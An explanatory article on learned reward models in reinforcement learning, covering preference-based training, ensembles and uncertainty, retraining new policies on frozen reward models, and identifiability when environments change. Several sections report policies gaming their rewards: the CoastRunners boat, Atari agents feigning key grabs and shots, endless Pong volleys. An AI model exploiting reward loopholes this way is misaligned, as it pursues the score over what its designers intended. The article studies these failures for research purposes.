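# Transfer and adversarial robustness of learned reward models

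## What is a learned reward model, and what would make it robust?

A reward model is a neural network that scores behaviour. Developers train it on human judgements, usually of which of two behaviours is better, and then use its scores to train a second system, called the policy. The policy might play a game, move a robot arm or write an answer. It learns by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which it acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more. Developers of language models also use reward models to rank candidate answers, filter data and grade other systems, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

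### The trouble with hand-written rewards

The older method is to write the reward as a formula. That works for Go, where a program can check who won. It works badly for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017). The formula would have to take the robot's sensor readings as input, and it isn't clear how to define "clean" in those terms.

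A reward formula that is nearly right can still train a policy to do the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it caught fire and rammed other boats as it did so. It never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

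Experts make such mistakes too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine published reward formulas for self-driving cars and computed the total reward each would give two drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total, though one of the nine came from a racing video game, where road safety doesn't matter. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to write a reward for a toy grid world in which an agent should eat as often as it can, but can only eat when it isn't thirsty. For 53% of them, the best possible policy under their reward was not the one they intended. Many had scored each situation by how good it looked in isolation, whereas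 the algorithm adds rewards up over time. If the reward for not being thirsty is too high, the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking instead of eating.

One way round this is to infer the reward from demonstrations, but that requires someone who can perform the task, and few people can control a many-jointed, non-human body well enough to make it run. Inferring the reward from comparisons only requires a judge who can recognise which behaviour is better.

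A learned reward can still have the CoastRunners problem. OpenAI warned in the same post that a neural network's scores might contain "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no sensible goal. These loopholes are harder to find than those in a hand-written formula, which a person can read and check.

### The loop

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, repeat four steps:

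1. Collect behaviour. The current policy, which acts at random to begin with, plays the game or moves a simulated robot, and the system records what happens.
2. Ask for comparisons. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one or declares a tie. If the person can't tell, the system throws the pair away.
3. Fit the reward model. A network learns to score each moment so that the clips people chose get the higher totals.
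4. Train the policy. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more from the reward model. The policy gets no reward from the game itself.

The adjusted policy behaves differently, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the cycle repeats. (In practice the steps run side by side.)

A learned reward model reduces the amount of human feedback needed to train a policy. Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to come close to a policy trained on the real reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of the seven games, but on Qbert, with human raters, it never learned to clear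 the first level. The most persuasive result may be that a simulated hopping robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

### From comparisons to scores

Step three needs some link between "A is better" and a number. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952: the chance that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Write $R(A)$ for the total score of clip A. Then

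$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is $7.39 / 10.11$, or about 73%. Training compares such predictions with what people chose, and minimises

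$$\text{loss} = -\sum \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the person picked A, this pair adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the person picked B, it adds $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training moves the two scores closer together and may reverse their order. A tie adds half of each amount. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71% and, more usefully, stops one careless click from forcing an extreme score.

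The formula depends only on the difference $R(A) - R(B)$. Adding 100 to every score, so that A has 102 and B has 101, leaves the difference at 1, the prediction at 73%, and the loss unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and a score of 5 means nothing on its own. Multiplying the scores does change the prediction, since doubling them to 4 and 2 raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by rescaling the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy.

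### Training against the score

With language models the two clips become two written responses to the same prompt, and the formula carries over unchanged. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a three-part system: collect human preferences, train a reward model, and optimise a policy without letting it drift too far from where it started. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that the policy maximises as

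$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting policy gave a certain answer one time in ten and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of moving.

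Best-of-n sampling also uses a reward model, but without training the policy. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This is easy to set up, but it still puts optimization pressure on the reward model, since a larger n gives more chances to draw a response that the reward model scores too highly.

The true reward is what the designers want. They train a reward model because usually nobody can compute the true reward. Experimenters work around this in two ways. In a game or simulation, they can hide the real score from the policy, have a program answer the comparisons using that score, and check against it afterwards, as Christiano and colleagues did in many of their runs. With language models, they often treat the scores of a larger or better reward model as the truth. This stand-in is called the gold reward model, and its own mistakes go unnoticed.

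### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of reward models that differ in their random starting point, their sample of the data, or both. The mean of their scores is used as the reward, and the spread is used to measure uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using neural-network ensembles this way for prediction in general. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

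Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between a reward model's scores, so members of an ensemble can give very different scores even when they agree on which response is better. Suppose one member scores two responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. Both prefer the first response by the same margin, yet the standard deviation of their scores for each response is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for attaching uncertainty to reward models, adds a term to the training loss that pulls every member's scores towards zero, and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

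The spread could stand for either of two kinds of uncertainty that a single probability doesn't distinguish. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) separates them. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance. Before a coin toss, even someone who knows everything about the coin can't say whether it will land heads or tails. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also put the odds at fifty-fifty when asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question.

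Human preference data involves both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Raters may split evenly over which of two jokes is funnier, and a thousand more raters would only confirm the split. If a reward model has never been trained on a comparison of two legal arguments, its uncertainty about them is epistemic, and more data could reduce it. RewardUQ describes the Bradley–Terry model as one in which the logistic formula accounts for all the randomness in people's answers, so any uncertainty about the score itself is epistemic. This is an assumption, and some researchers instead give each score its own random noise.

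More data may not fix the problem if it is the same kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of the usual data reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation obtained another way removes it. Reward models seem to face a similar problem. For example, another ten thousand comparisons of ordinary driving may not reduce a model's uncertainty about a manoeuvre that no ordinary driver makes.

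### Three tests, and why held-out accuracy is none of them

A robust reward model would pass three tests:

- It gives correct scores on tasks, environments and kinds of input that its training data did not include.
- Its scores stay correct when a policy searches for its mistakes.
- Its uncertainty is high where its scores are wrong.

A reward model can pass one test of robustness and fail another. It could judge unfamiliar tasks well when the behaviour is ordinary, yet still have a flaw that optimising a policy against it would expose. An ensemble that produces inaccurate scores could be quite safe to use if it reliably flagged them.

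Reward model builders usually report accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often the model ranks the chosen item higher in labelled pairs set aside from training. Because those pairs come from the same tasks as the training data, this accuracy doesn't measure performance on new tasks. It also doesn't measure confidence. A model that is right 90% of the time has the same accuracy whether it is unsure about exactly the 10% it gets wrong or confident about them. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, therefore has to be measured separately.

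The damage is greatest for the test that involves search, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that one response in a thousand is gibberish that the reward model scores above everything else, and that it ranks all other responses perfectly. A random pair includes the gibberish about 0.2% of the time, so held-out accuracy is 99.8%. With best-of-n at n = 1,000, the chance that at least one draw is gibberish is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, and best-of-n selects the gibberish whenever it appears. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could learn to write nothing else, because training changes which responses the policy produces while the reward model stays the same. True quality can therefore fall while the score rises, and researchers have fitted formulas to this pattern.

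Razin and colleagues point out that during training a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other systems' outputs may be misleading. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one if it gives nearly equal scores to all the policy's likely responses. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them.

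Experiments mostly support this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that accuracy correlates with the quality of the resulting policy, but that reward models of similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, also compared its scores with policy quality. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about equal quality. Quality dropped significantly when the reward model and policy started from different base models or were trained on different prompts. So accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but among the rest, a shared base model and prompts mattered more.

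The plainest demonstration is still from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on comparisons of clips gathered at the beginning of training, instead of adding fresh ones as the policy learned. The labels came from the game's real score, so human error played no part. On Pong this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. Their explanation is that the policy's behaviour had changed and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. The early clips probably contained many lost points and few won ones, since an untrained policy loses nearly every rally. Held-out pairs from those same clips would have had the same gap, so the reward model could still have ranked them very well.

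Fresh comparisons correct such errors only when the policy encounters them. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model may be unsound even if the policy trained alongside it behaves well. Almost nothing constrains the model's scores away from the training data, they argue, and a new policy trained from scratch may visit states that the old one had long since stopped visiting.

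## Can a frozen reward model train a new agent at the same task?

Relearning is the easiest kind of transfer, since the task and environment stay the same and only the learner is new. Researchers freeze a reward model, which means they stop training it on new comparisons, and use its scores to train a new, randomly initialized policy. If the scores describe the task correctly, the new policy should perform about as well as the original, but in several experiments it performed much worse.

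### Why joint training hides mistakes

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. Once it can walk, nearly all the new clips show walking. The reward model might then give a high score to some odd way of falling over, but this would do no harm because the policy no longer falls that way. If it started to, people would mark the falls down in the next batch of clips.

A new policy has neither protection, since it begins by flailing about and nobody labels what it does.

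Someone who only wants one policy can ignore this and throw the reward model away after training. But McKinney and colleagues argue that the method has then really learned a policy, with the reward as a training aid. A reward model that had captured the task could also train a policy with a stronger algorithm or a different kind of network. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) counted this among the attractions of reward modelling, but they pointed out that it requires accurate scores in states that no policy has visited yet. A new policy has no incentive to explore good behaviour that the reward model underrates in those states, and it has an incentive to seek out bad behaviour that the model overrates.

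### Nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) includes the first substantial relearning test. The researchers trained policies on nine games. Each policy began by imitating a human expert and then went through the usual loop for 50 million steps, with up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program that could read the game's score made the comparisons.

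They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than joint training in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the predicted reward rose during training while the real score collapsed.

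*Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, describes what the new policies were doing:

- In Hero, the policy took shots that looked as if they would hit a spider but barely missed.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, it repeated a move that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't.
- In Private Eye, it acted as though it was about to capture a suspect, without capturing one.

In each case the reward model rewarded the approach to an event instead of the event itself. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to imprecise timing, which comparing clips could produce. Suppose the player jumps towards a key and grabs it half a second later, and the grab is worth 1 point. A correct reward model gives 0 for the jump and 1 for the grab, while a faulty one reverses these values. Any clip that contains both moments totals 1 under either model, so the Bradley–Terry formula makes identical predictions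 and training can't distinguish them. Only a clip that shows the jump or the grab alone would separate the two models. A policy that has imitated an expert probably doesn't miss the key very often. A new policy can learn that missing earns the same reward, and since the key is still there, it can jump again for more reward.

The plots of predicted against true reward fit this account. The two rewards generally matched better over 1,000 steps than over 25, as they would if the reward model rewarded the right events but got their timing slightly wrong. But nobody tested whether correcting the timing would remove the exploits.

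Six of the nine games showed no such collapse. The three that did are the three that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. In two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none at all, and comparing such a pair teaches the reward model very little. On the other hand, the frozen models came from the most successful runs, so one can't blame the failures on a reward model that had already done badly. In Private Eye, joint training could even beat training on the real score, with an average of about 52,000 points against 42,500 for a policy trained with the same algorithm on the game's own reward. (That version also used labels generated automatically from the expert's play.)

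Joint training also produced loopholes, but they didn't last. The score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, until new comparisons lowered the predicted reward for the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. Correcting exploits this way requires a person to keep giving feedback for as long as the policy is learning, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to reuse the reward model afterwards.

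### A better teacher's dataset can be worse

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes relearning fail. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. In each run of reward learning, a program answered 2,000 comparisons, choosing randomly with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the true reward. The researchers varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They did ten runs of reward learning at each setting and trained five new policies on each frozen reward model, for a total of fifty new policies per setting.

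More training improved the original policy, which was trained alongside the reward model, but made new policies trained on the frozen reward model worse. Ranking the settings by the original policy's performance would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

The number of comparisons was the same throughout, so the extra training could affect the reward model only by changing the behaviour that the original policy supplied for comparison. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, the clips cluster where the true reward is high, because the policy ran well for most of training. In one from a 1-million-step run, the clips cover the range from bad to good more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the first reward model in effect overfitted to good running and was trained on too little of the transition from bad running to good, which is where a new policy has to start.

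The reversal is an experimental result, and the example datasets clearly differ, but it is a hypothesis that this difference explains the reversal. A direct test would add clips of bad running to the 8-million-step dataset and check whether the new policies recover, but the paper doesn't include one.

The effect also failed to appear in a simpler setting. In a 10-by-10 grid world, where the policy earns 10 for reaching the opposite corner of the bottom row, the new policies did slightly better than the originals, however long the originals trained. After about 400,000 steps, the learned reward began to drift from the true one, as measured by a distance that ignores scale, but the new policies did no worse. The proposed explanation is that a small grid doesn't produce partly good reward models. Either the original policy finds the best behaviour under the current reward in every round, in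 which case a new policy finds it too, or it explores too little and reward learning fails completely. This is plausible, and it means that the evidence for the budget effect comes from only one environment.

### Two rooms and a spurious peak

A reward model can also fail by rewarding a new policy for going to the wrong place. McKinney and colleagues built a 20-by-20 grid divided into an inside room and an outside room by a wall across the middle with a gap two cells wide. The policy earns reward for staying in the inside room. Once the original policy learns this, it seldom goes outside, so the dataset contains few clips of the outside room and the reward model's scores there can be almost anything.

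Here the researchers calculated a near-optimal policy for each frozen reward directly instead of training one by trial and error, so bad luck during training can't explain the results. Over 20 random seeds, some new policies based on a single reward model did substantially better than the original policy, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns close to zero. When the reward was the mean of five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original policies.

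A policy looks for the highest score on the map, and one bad cell is enough to attract it. Imagine that every inside cell correctly scores 2, and that each of the 200 outside cells gets a random score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that a given outside cell scores above 2 is only 2.3%, but the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{200} \approx 0.99$$

Averaging five reward models whose errors are independent reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. A score of 2 is then about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the chance that any outside cell reaches it drops below 0.1%. Averaging lowers the peak scores in the outside room without adding any information about that room.

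The numbers are invented, and a real network's scores for neighbouring cells aren't independent. But the paper has stronger evidence for this mechanism than for the HalfCheetah one, because the grid is small enough to inspect every cell. McKinney and colleagues show that a single network has reward delusions, or spuriously high scores, in the outside room, and that the highest score anywhere on the map tends to be lower for the ensemble. Averaging helps only if the members make different mistakes, because a peak shared by all five remains in the average.

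The HalfCheetah runs used a single network, so the paper doesn't show whether an ensemble would have helped relearning there. If the trouble is that the reward model can't distinguish bad running from slightly less bad running, I would not expect averaging several models to supply the missing comparisons. The true reward in HalfCheetah is close to a linear formula, and McKinney and colleagues warn that using ensembles and training the original policy less may not help at larger scale.

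### Relearning tests since 2025

Later results are more mixed, and some are encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward and corrects it with feedback. To check for the fragility that McKinney and colleagues had described, the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards with different random seeds. The new policies were close to optimal in all three simulated tasks: traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management.

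However, the glucose policy got worse when it was trained for many more steps than the repair process had used. The paper recommends training a new policy for about as long as the policies trained during the repair. That's a sensible precaution, but a reward that described the task correctly wouldn't need a limit on training length. The limit also rules out using the reward model later with a more powerful learner, which is one of the main reasons to keep one.

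In an experiment on Arctic shipping, a new policy trained on a frozen reward did better than the policy trained jointly with that reward, the reverse of the usual pattern. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) uses several methods of inverse reinforcement learning to infer rewards from demonstrated routes, then tests them on destinations left out of training, which is slightly harder than relearning the same task. With one method, PEMIRL, the jointly trained policy reached its destination in only 4.2% of episodes, while the new policy reached it in 59.2% and random movement in 8.9%. So the original policy's performance doesn't prove whether the reward is good or bad.

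Two other results from the same study make that 59% harder to interpret. In one control, the frozen reward was the output of a network trained to tell demonstrated behaviour from the policy's own. It did about as well, at 61.7%, though it varied more between seeds. Reaching the destination therefore doesn't show that a method has recovered what the ships' crews were aiming for. The method that fitted the demonstrated routes best gave an unreliable reward for new policies, with a success rate of 35% and a spread of 24 points across seeds, so fit to the data was a poor guide to relearning in this study.

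The third test keeps the same policy and freezes only the reward model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) proposes a gate that decides which new experience a policy may learn from. To test the gate's contribution, the researchers removed it and trained the policy on a reward model frozen after an initial period of data collection. The frozen model was enough in environments where the early data already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the early data didn't capture it, and the policy hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

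Continuing to update a reward model helps only if the new labels are better than the model's current scores. In Atari, the new comparisons reflected the real score and so gave exploits lower ratings, which is why freezing the reward model caused trouble there. Freezing was safer in the 2026 experiment because the new data carried an observed reward that was itself open to hacking, and a reward model that kept learning from it would have learned to reward the hack.

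### Asking about behaviour that hasn't happened

If the trouble is missing data, one remedy is to collect comparisons or ratings for states that the policy doesn't visit. Waiting for a policy to stumble on them could take a long time, and some are dangerous. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* to synthesise such behaviour and ask people about it. Their method, called ReQueST, works as follows:

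1. Record exploration of the environment and train a model that predicts what happens after each action.
2. Use this model to construct imaginary clips that would be informative to label.
3. Ask a person to mark each moment as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on the answers, and repeat until the person is satisfied.

The imaginary clips come in four kinds. Some maximise the disagreement between ensemble members. Some maximise the predicted reward, to bring exploits to light before a policy finds them, and some minimise it, to check what the model counts as unsafe. The rest are as different as possible from earlier clips. In each case the method searches for

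$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ is how well the clip $\tau$ serves the chosen purpose, $p(\tau)$ is how likely such a clip is in the environment, and $\lambda$ sets the price of being unrealistic. Suppose a strange clip has $J = 0.6$ and $\log p = -10$, and an ordinary one has $J = 0.2$ and $\log p = -2$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the strange clip wins, by 0.50 to 0.18. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the ordinary one wins, by 0 to −0.4.

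The clearest demonstration is a navigation task on a square, with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. Agents start near the goal in training and near the trap in testing, so the test changes the starting point as well as the learner. The methods compared with ReQueST use labels only for behaviour in the training environment, so they never learned about the trap, and their policies fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its policy avoided the trap entirely.

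The early queries also exposed a loophole. The demonstrations led up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model had extrapolated that going further in that direction, past the goal, was even better. The reward-maximising clips therefore ended up in the far corner, where the user (here a program with access to the true reward) labelled them neutral. Oddly, leaving out these clips did no harm in this task as long as the other three kinds remained, but leaving out the clips that maximised disagreement was harmful.

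Reddy and colleagues say they designed the navigation task to suit their method. When they tested in the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour, and in some cases did worse. The same was true of a digit-recognition task. Imaginary clips seem to help mainly when real ones leave out something that will matter later. In a car-racing game, ReQueST outperformed the comparison methods even with the same starting conditions in training and testing, apparently because those methods rarely drove off the road and so collected few examples of unsafe driving.

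Above all, ReQueST requires a good predictive model of the environment. For the navigation task, the researchers coded one by hand. In the racing game, clips optimised without constraints were incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start each clip from a real situation and limit it to what was possible under the predictive model. Random exploration may also run into the dangers the method is meant to avoid.

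Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The policy had to collect three apples in a first-person 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring safely to supply data for the predictive model. Rating the imagined clips took another 10 hours, and performance levelled off after about 250 of the 700 ratings. Most of the human time went into the predictive model, which could in principle serve many tasks.

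The resulting system ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning policy with access to the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. With ReQueST, the only falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes, and there were 3 to 20 times fewer of them. This isn't a pure test of the learned reward, because Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. The contractors' ratings followed the distance to the nearest apple, so the best behaviour under the learned reward alone was to walk up to an apple and stand there.

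The method also depends on a person recognising danger in a clip, preferably shortly before the harm becomes irreversible. There are plenty of near misses to label at the edge of an arena, but a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip. Rahtz and colleagues suggest training on plastic cups first and hoping that the training transfers to porcelain.

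## When does a reward learned in one environment give the right behaviour in another?

Training a new policy in the same environment can expose errors in a frozen reward model, but a new environment can expose errors that no policy in the old one would reveal, because it changes which choices matter. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a minimal example. An agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user likes A best and C least. The reward model has learned the order A, C, B. Any policy that maximises this reward goes to A, so its behaviour looks perfect. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three.

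Many reward functions fit the data from one environment equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. This is known as the identification problem. Whether it does harm depends on how the candidate reward functions differ. Some differences never affect the best behaviour in any environment, while others have no effect during training but a large effect elsewhere.

### Differences that never matter

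Suppose a robot starts in room S and earns a reward of 10 for reaching room G, where the episode ends. It can go straight there or pass through room M first. Other moves earn nothing. A discount factor of γ = 0.9 makes a reward worth 10% less for each step of delay, so the direct route is worth 10 and the detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Potential shaping assigns every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

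$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Take Φ(S) = 2, Φ(M) = 20 and Φ(G) = 0. (A state that ends the episode must have potential 0.)

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to G | 10 | 10 + 0 − 2 = 8 |
| S to M | 0 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 |
| M to G | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

The direct route is still better, even though the 16 for entering M looks like a serious mistake. The direct route is now worth 8, and the detour is worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both lost exactly 2, so the difference is still 1. The robot can't gain by going back and forth between S and M either, because returning to S earns 0.9 × 2 − 20 = −18.2.

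In general, whatever the robot gains by entering a state it pays back on leaving. Over T steps the extra terms add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term shrinks to zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. This holds whatever the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of where each action leads), so the added reward never changes which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, along with the converse that any other form of added reward changes the best policy for some original reward and some dynamics.

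Shaping is only safe if the reward model's input includes the state the action led to. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward model given only the current state and the action builds the old dynamics into its scores. In the example, it would learn to give 16 for "push the door to M". If the robot is then placed in a building where that door is jammed, each push leaves it in S but still earns 16. Pushing forever is worth 16 / (1 − 0.9) = 160, so the best policy under this reward never goes to G. A shaped reward that took the next state into account would give each push 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, for a total of −2, and the robot would take the direct route.

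### Differences that cancel only on average

Access to the next state causes a different problem when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to a table, after which the episode ends. If it takes a shortcut across a polished floor, it delivers the cup 90% of the time and drops it the other 10%. The true reward is 10 for delivering the cup this way and −10 for dropping it, so the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8 on average. A longer, carpeted route is worth 5 for certain, so the robot should take the shortcut.

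A faulty reward model gives 7 for delivering the cup and 17 for dropping it. It ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order, but the average is still 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = 8. The robot still takes the shortcut, and an expert's demonstrations fit the faulty reward as well as the correct one.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of change S′-redistribution. It moves reward between the possible next states S′ and keeps the average for each state and action the same:

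$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,S')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R_1(s,a,S')\right]$$

Here τ(s,a) is the probability distribution over next states after action a in state s. The definition also allows any reward for a transition that can't happen in the training environment.

Now someone waxes the floor, and the robot drops the cup half the time. The shortcut's average true reward falls to 0, so the robot should take the carpeted route. But its average under the faulty reward rises to 12, so the robot keeps taking the shortcut and breaks half the cups.

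Theorem 4.2 in the same paper generalises this. Take any true reward R₁, any training dynamics τ₁ and any new dynamics τ₂, and write down whatever target value L(s,a) you like for each state and action. Some reward R₂ then has the same averages as R₁ in the training environment, and has an average of L(s,a) in the new environment wherever the dynamics have changed. The proof solves two linear equations for each affected state and action. For the cup, with x the reward for delivering it and y the reward for dropping it, they are

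$$0.9x + 0.1y = 8, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = L$$

and the solution is x = 10 − 0.25L and y = 2.25L − 10. L = 0 gives the true reward, and L = 12 gives the faulty one. L = 100 gives −15 for delivering the cup and 215 for dropping it, which also fits the training environment perfectly. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

The theorem applies to any data that depend on the reward only through the Q-function, which is the long-run value of each action in each state. That includes even unlimited demonstrations by an optimal expert. Such data can't guarantee anything about how the learned reward will score actions whose results have changed.

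But the theorem proves only that bad rewards exist, not that training is likely to find one. Small changes in dynamics also do damage only when the rewards are extreme. If waxing the floor raised the drop rate from 10% to only 11%, a faulty average of 12 would require rewards of −32 for delivering the cup and 368 for dropping it. A neural network probably wouldn't learn such extreme values unless something favoured them, although nothing in the data rules them out.

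Human comparisons are more informative than demonstrations here. A rater who watches one clip of a delivery and one of a dropped cup can say which is better, and 7 and 17 would then be the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of clips determine the reward of every transition that is possible in training. The proof assumes that raters' mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that the clips include single steps and empty clips. Real raters watch clips a second or more long, which can hide errors in timing, as happened in the Atari games. The comparisons also don't determine the rewards of transitions that are impossible in training, some of which may be possible in a new environment.

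Theorem 4.2 requires rewards that depend on the next state. A reward model that takes only the state and the action as input assigns a single number to "take the shortcut", so it can't redistribute reward between next states. That removes the ambiguity but doesn't protect the cups, because the model still assigns 8 to the shortcut on the waxed floor, where the true average is 0. Leaving out the next state is harmless only if the true reward doesn't depend on it.

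### Rewards that see only the state

Fu and colleagues restrict the reward further, to a function of the current state alone. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns from demonstrations. It trains a network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's, rewards the policy for looking like the expert, and alternates between the two. Inside the discriminator is a score with two learned parts:

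$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. h is meant to absorb any shaping, such as hints about the best route, and leave the task itself in g. After training, the researchers discard h and use g as the reward in the new environment.

They prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant under these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
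- The training environment is deterministic, so each action has one possible result.
- The method has trained to its optimum on an expert that is itself optimal (in a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness).
- The states are all linked, where two states are linked if a single state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the requirement that the true reward depend only on the state.

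The cup example shows why determinism matters. If the rewards are attached to two end states, "cup on table" and "cup broken", the pairs (10, −10) and (7, 17) still give the shortcut the same average reward. The expert therefore behaves identically under both, so making the reward state-only doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

The condition on links rules out environments like a chessboard on which every move changes the colour of the square. A learned reward could include a spurious bonus for white squares, and the piece would collect it on alternate moves whatever route it took, so the bonus would never affect its choices. In a new environment where the piece can stay put, it would stay on a white square to keep collecting the bonus. Letting the piece stay put during training fixes this.

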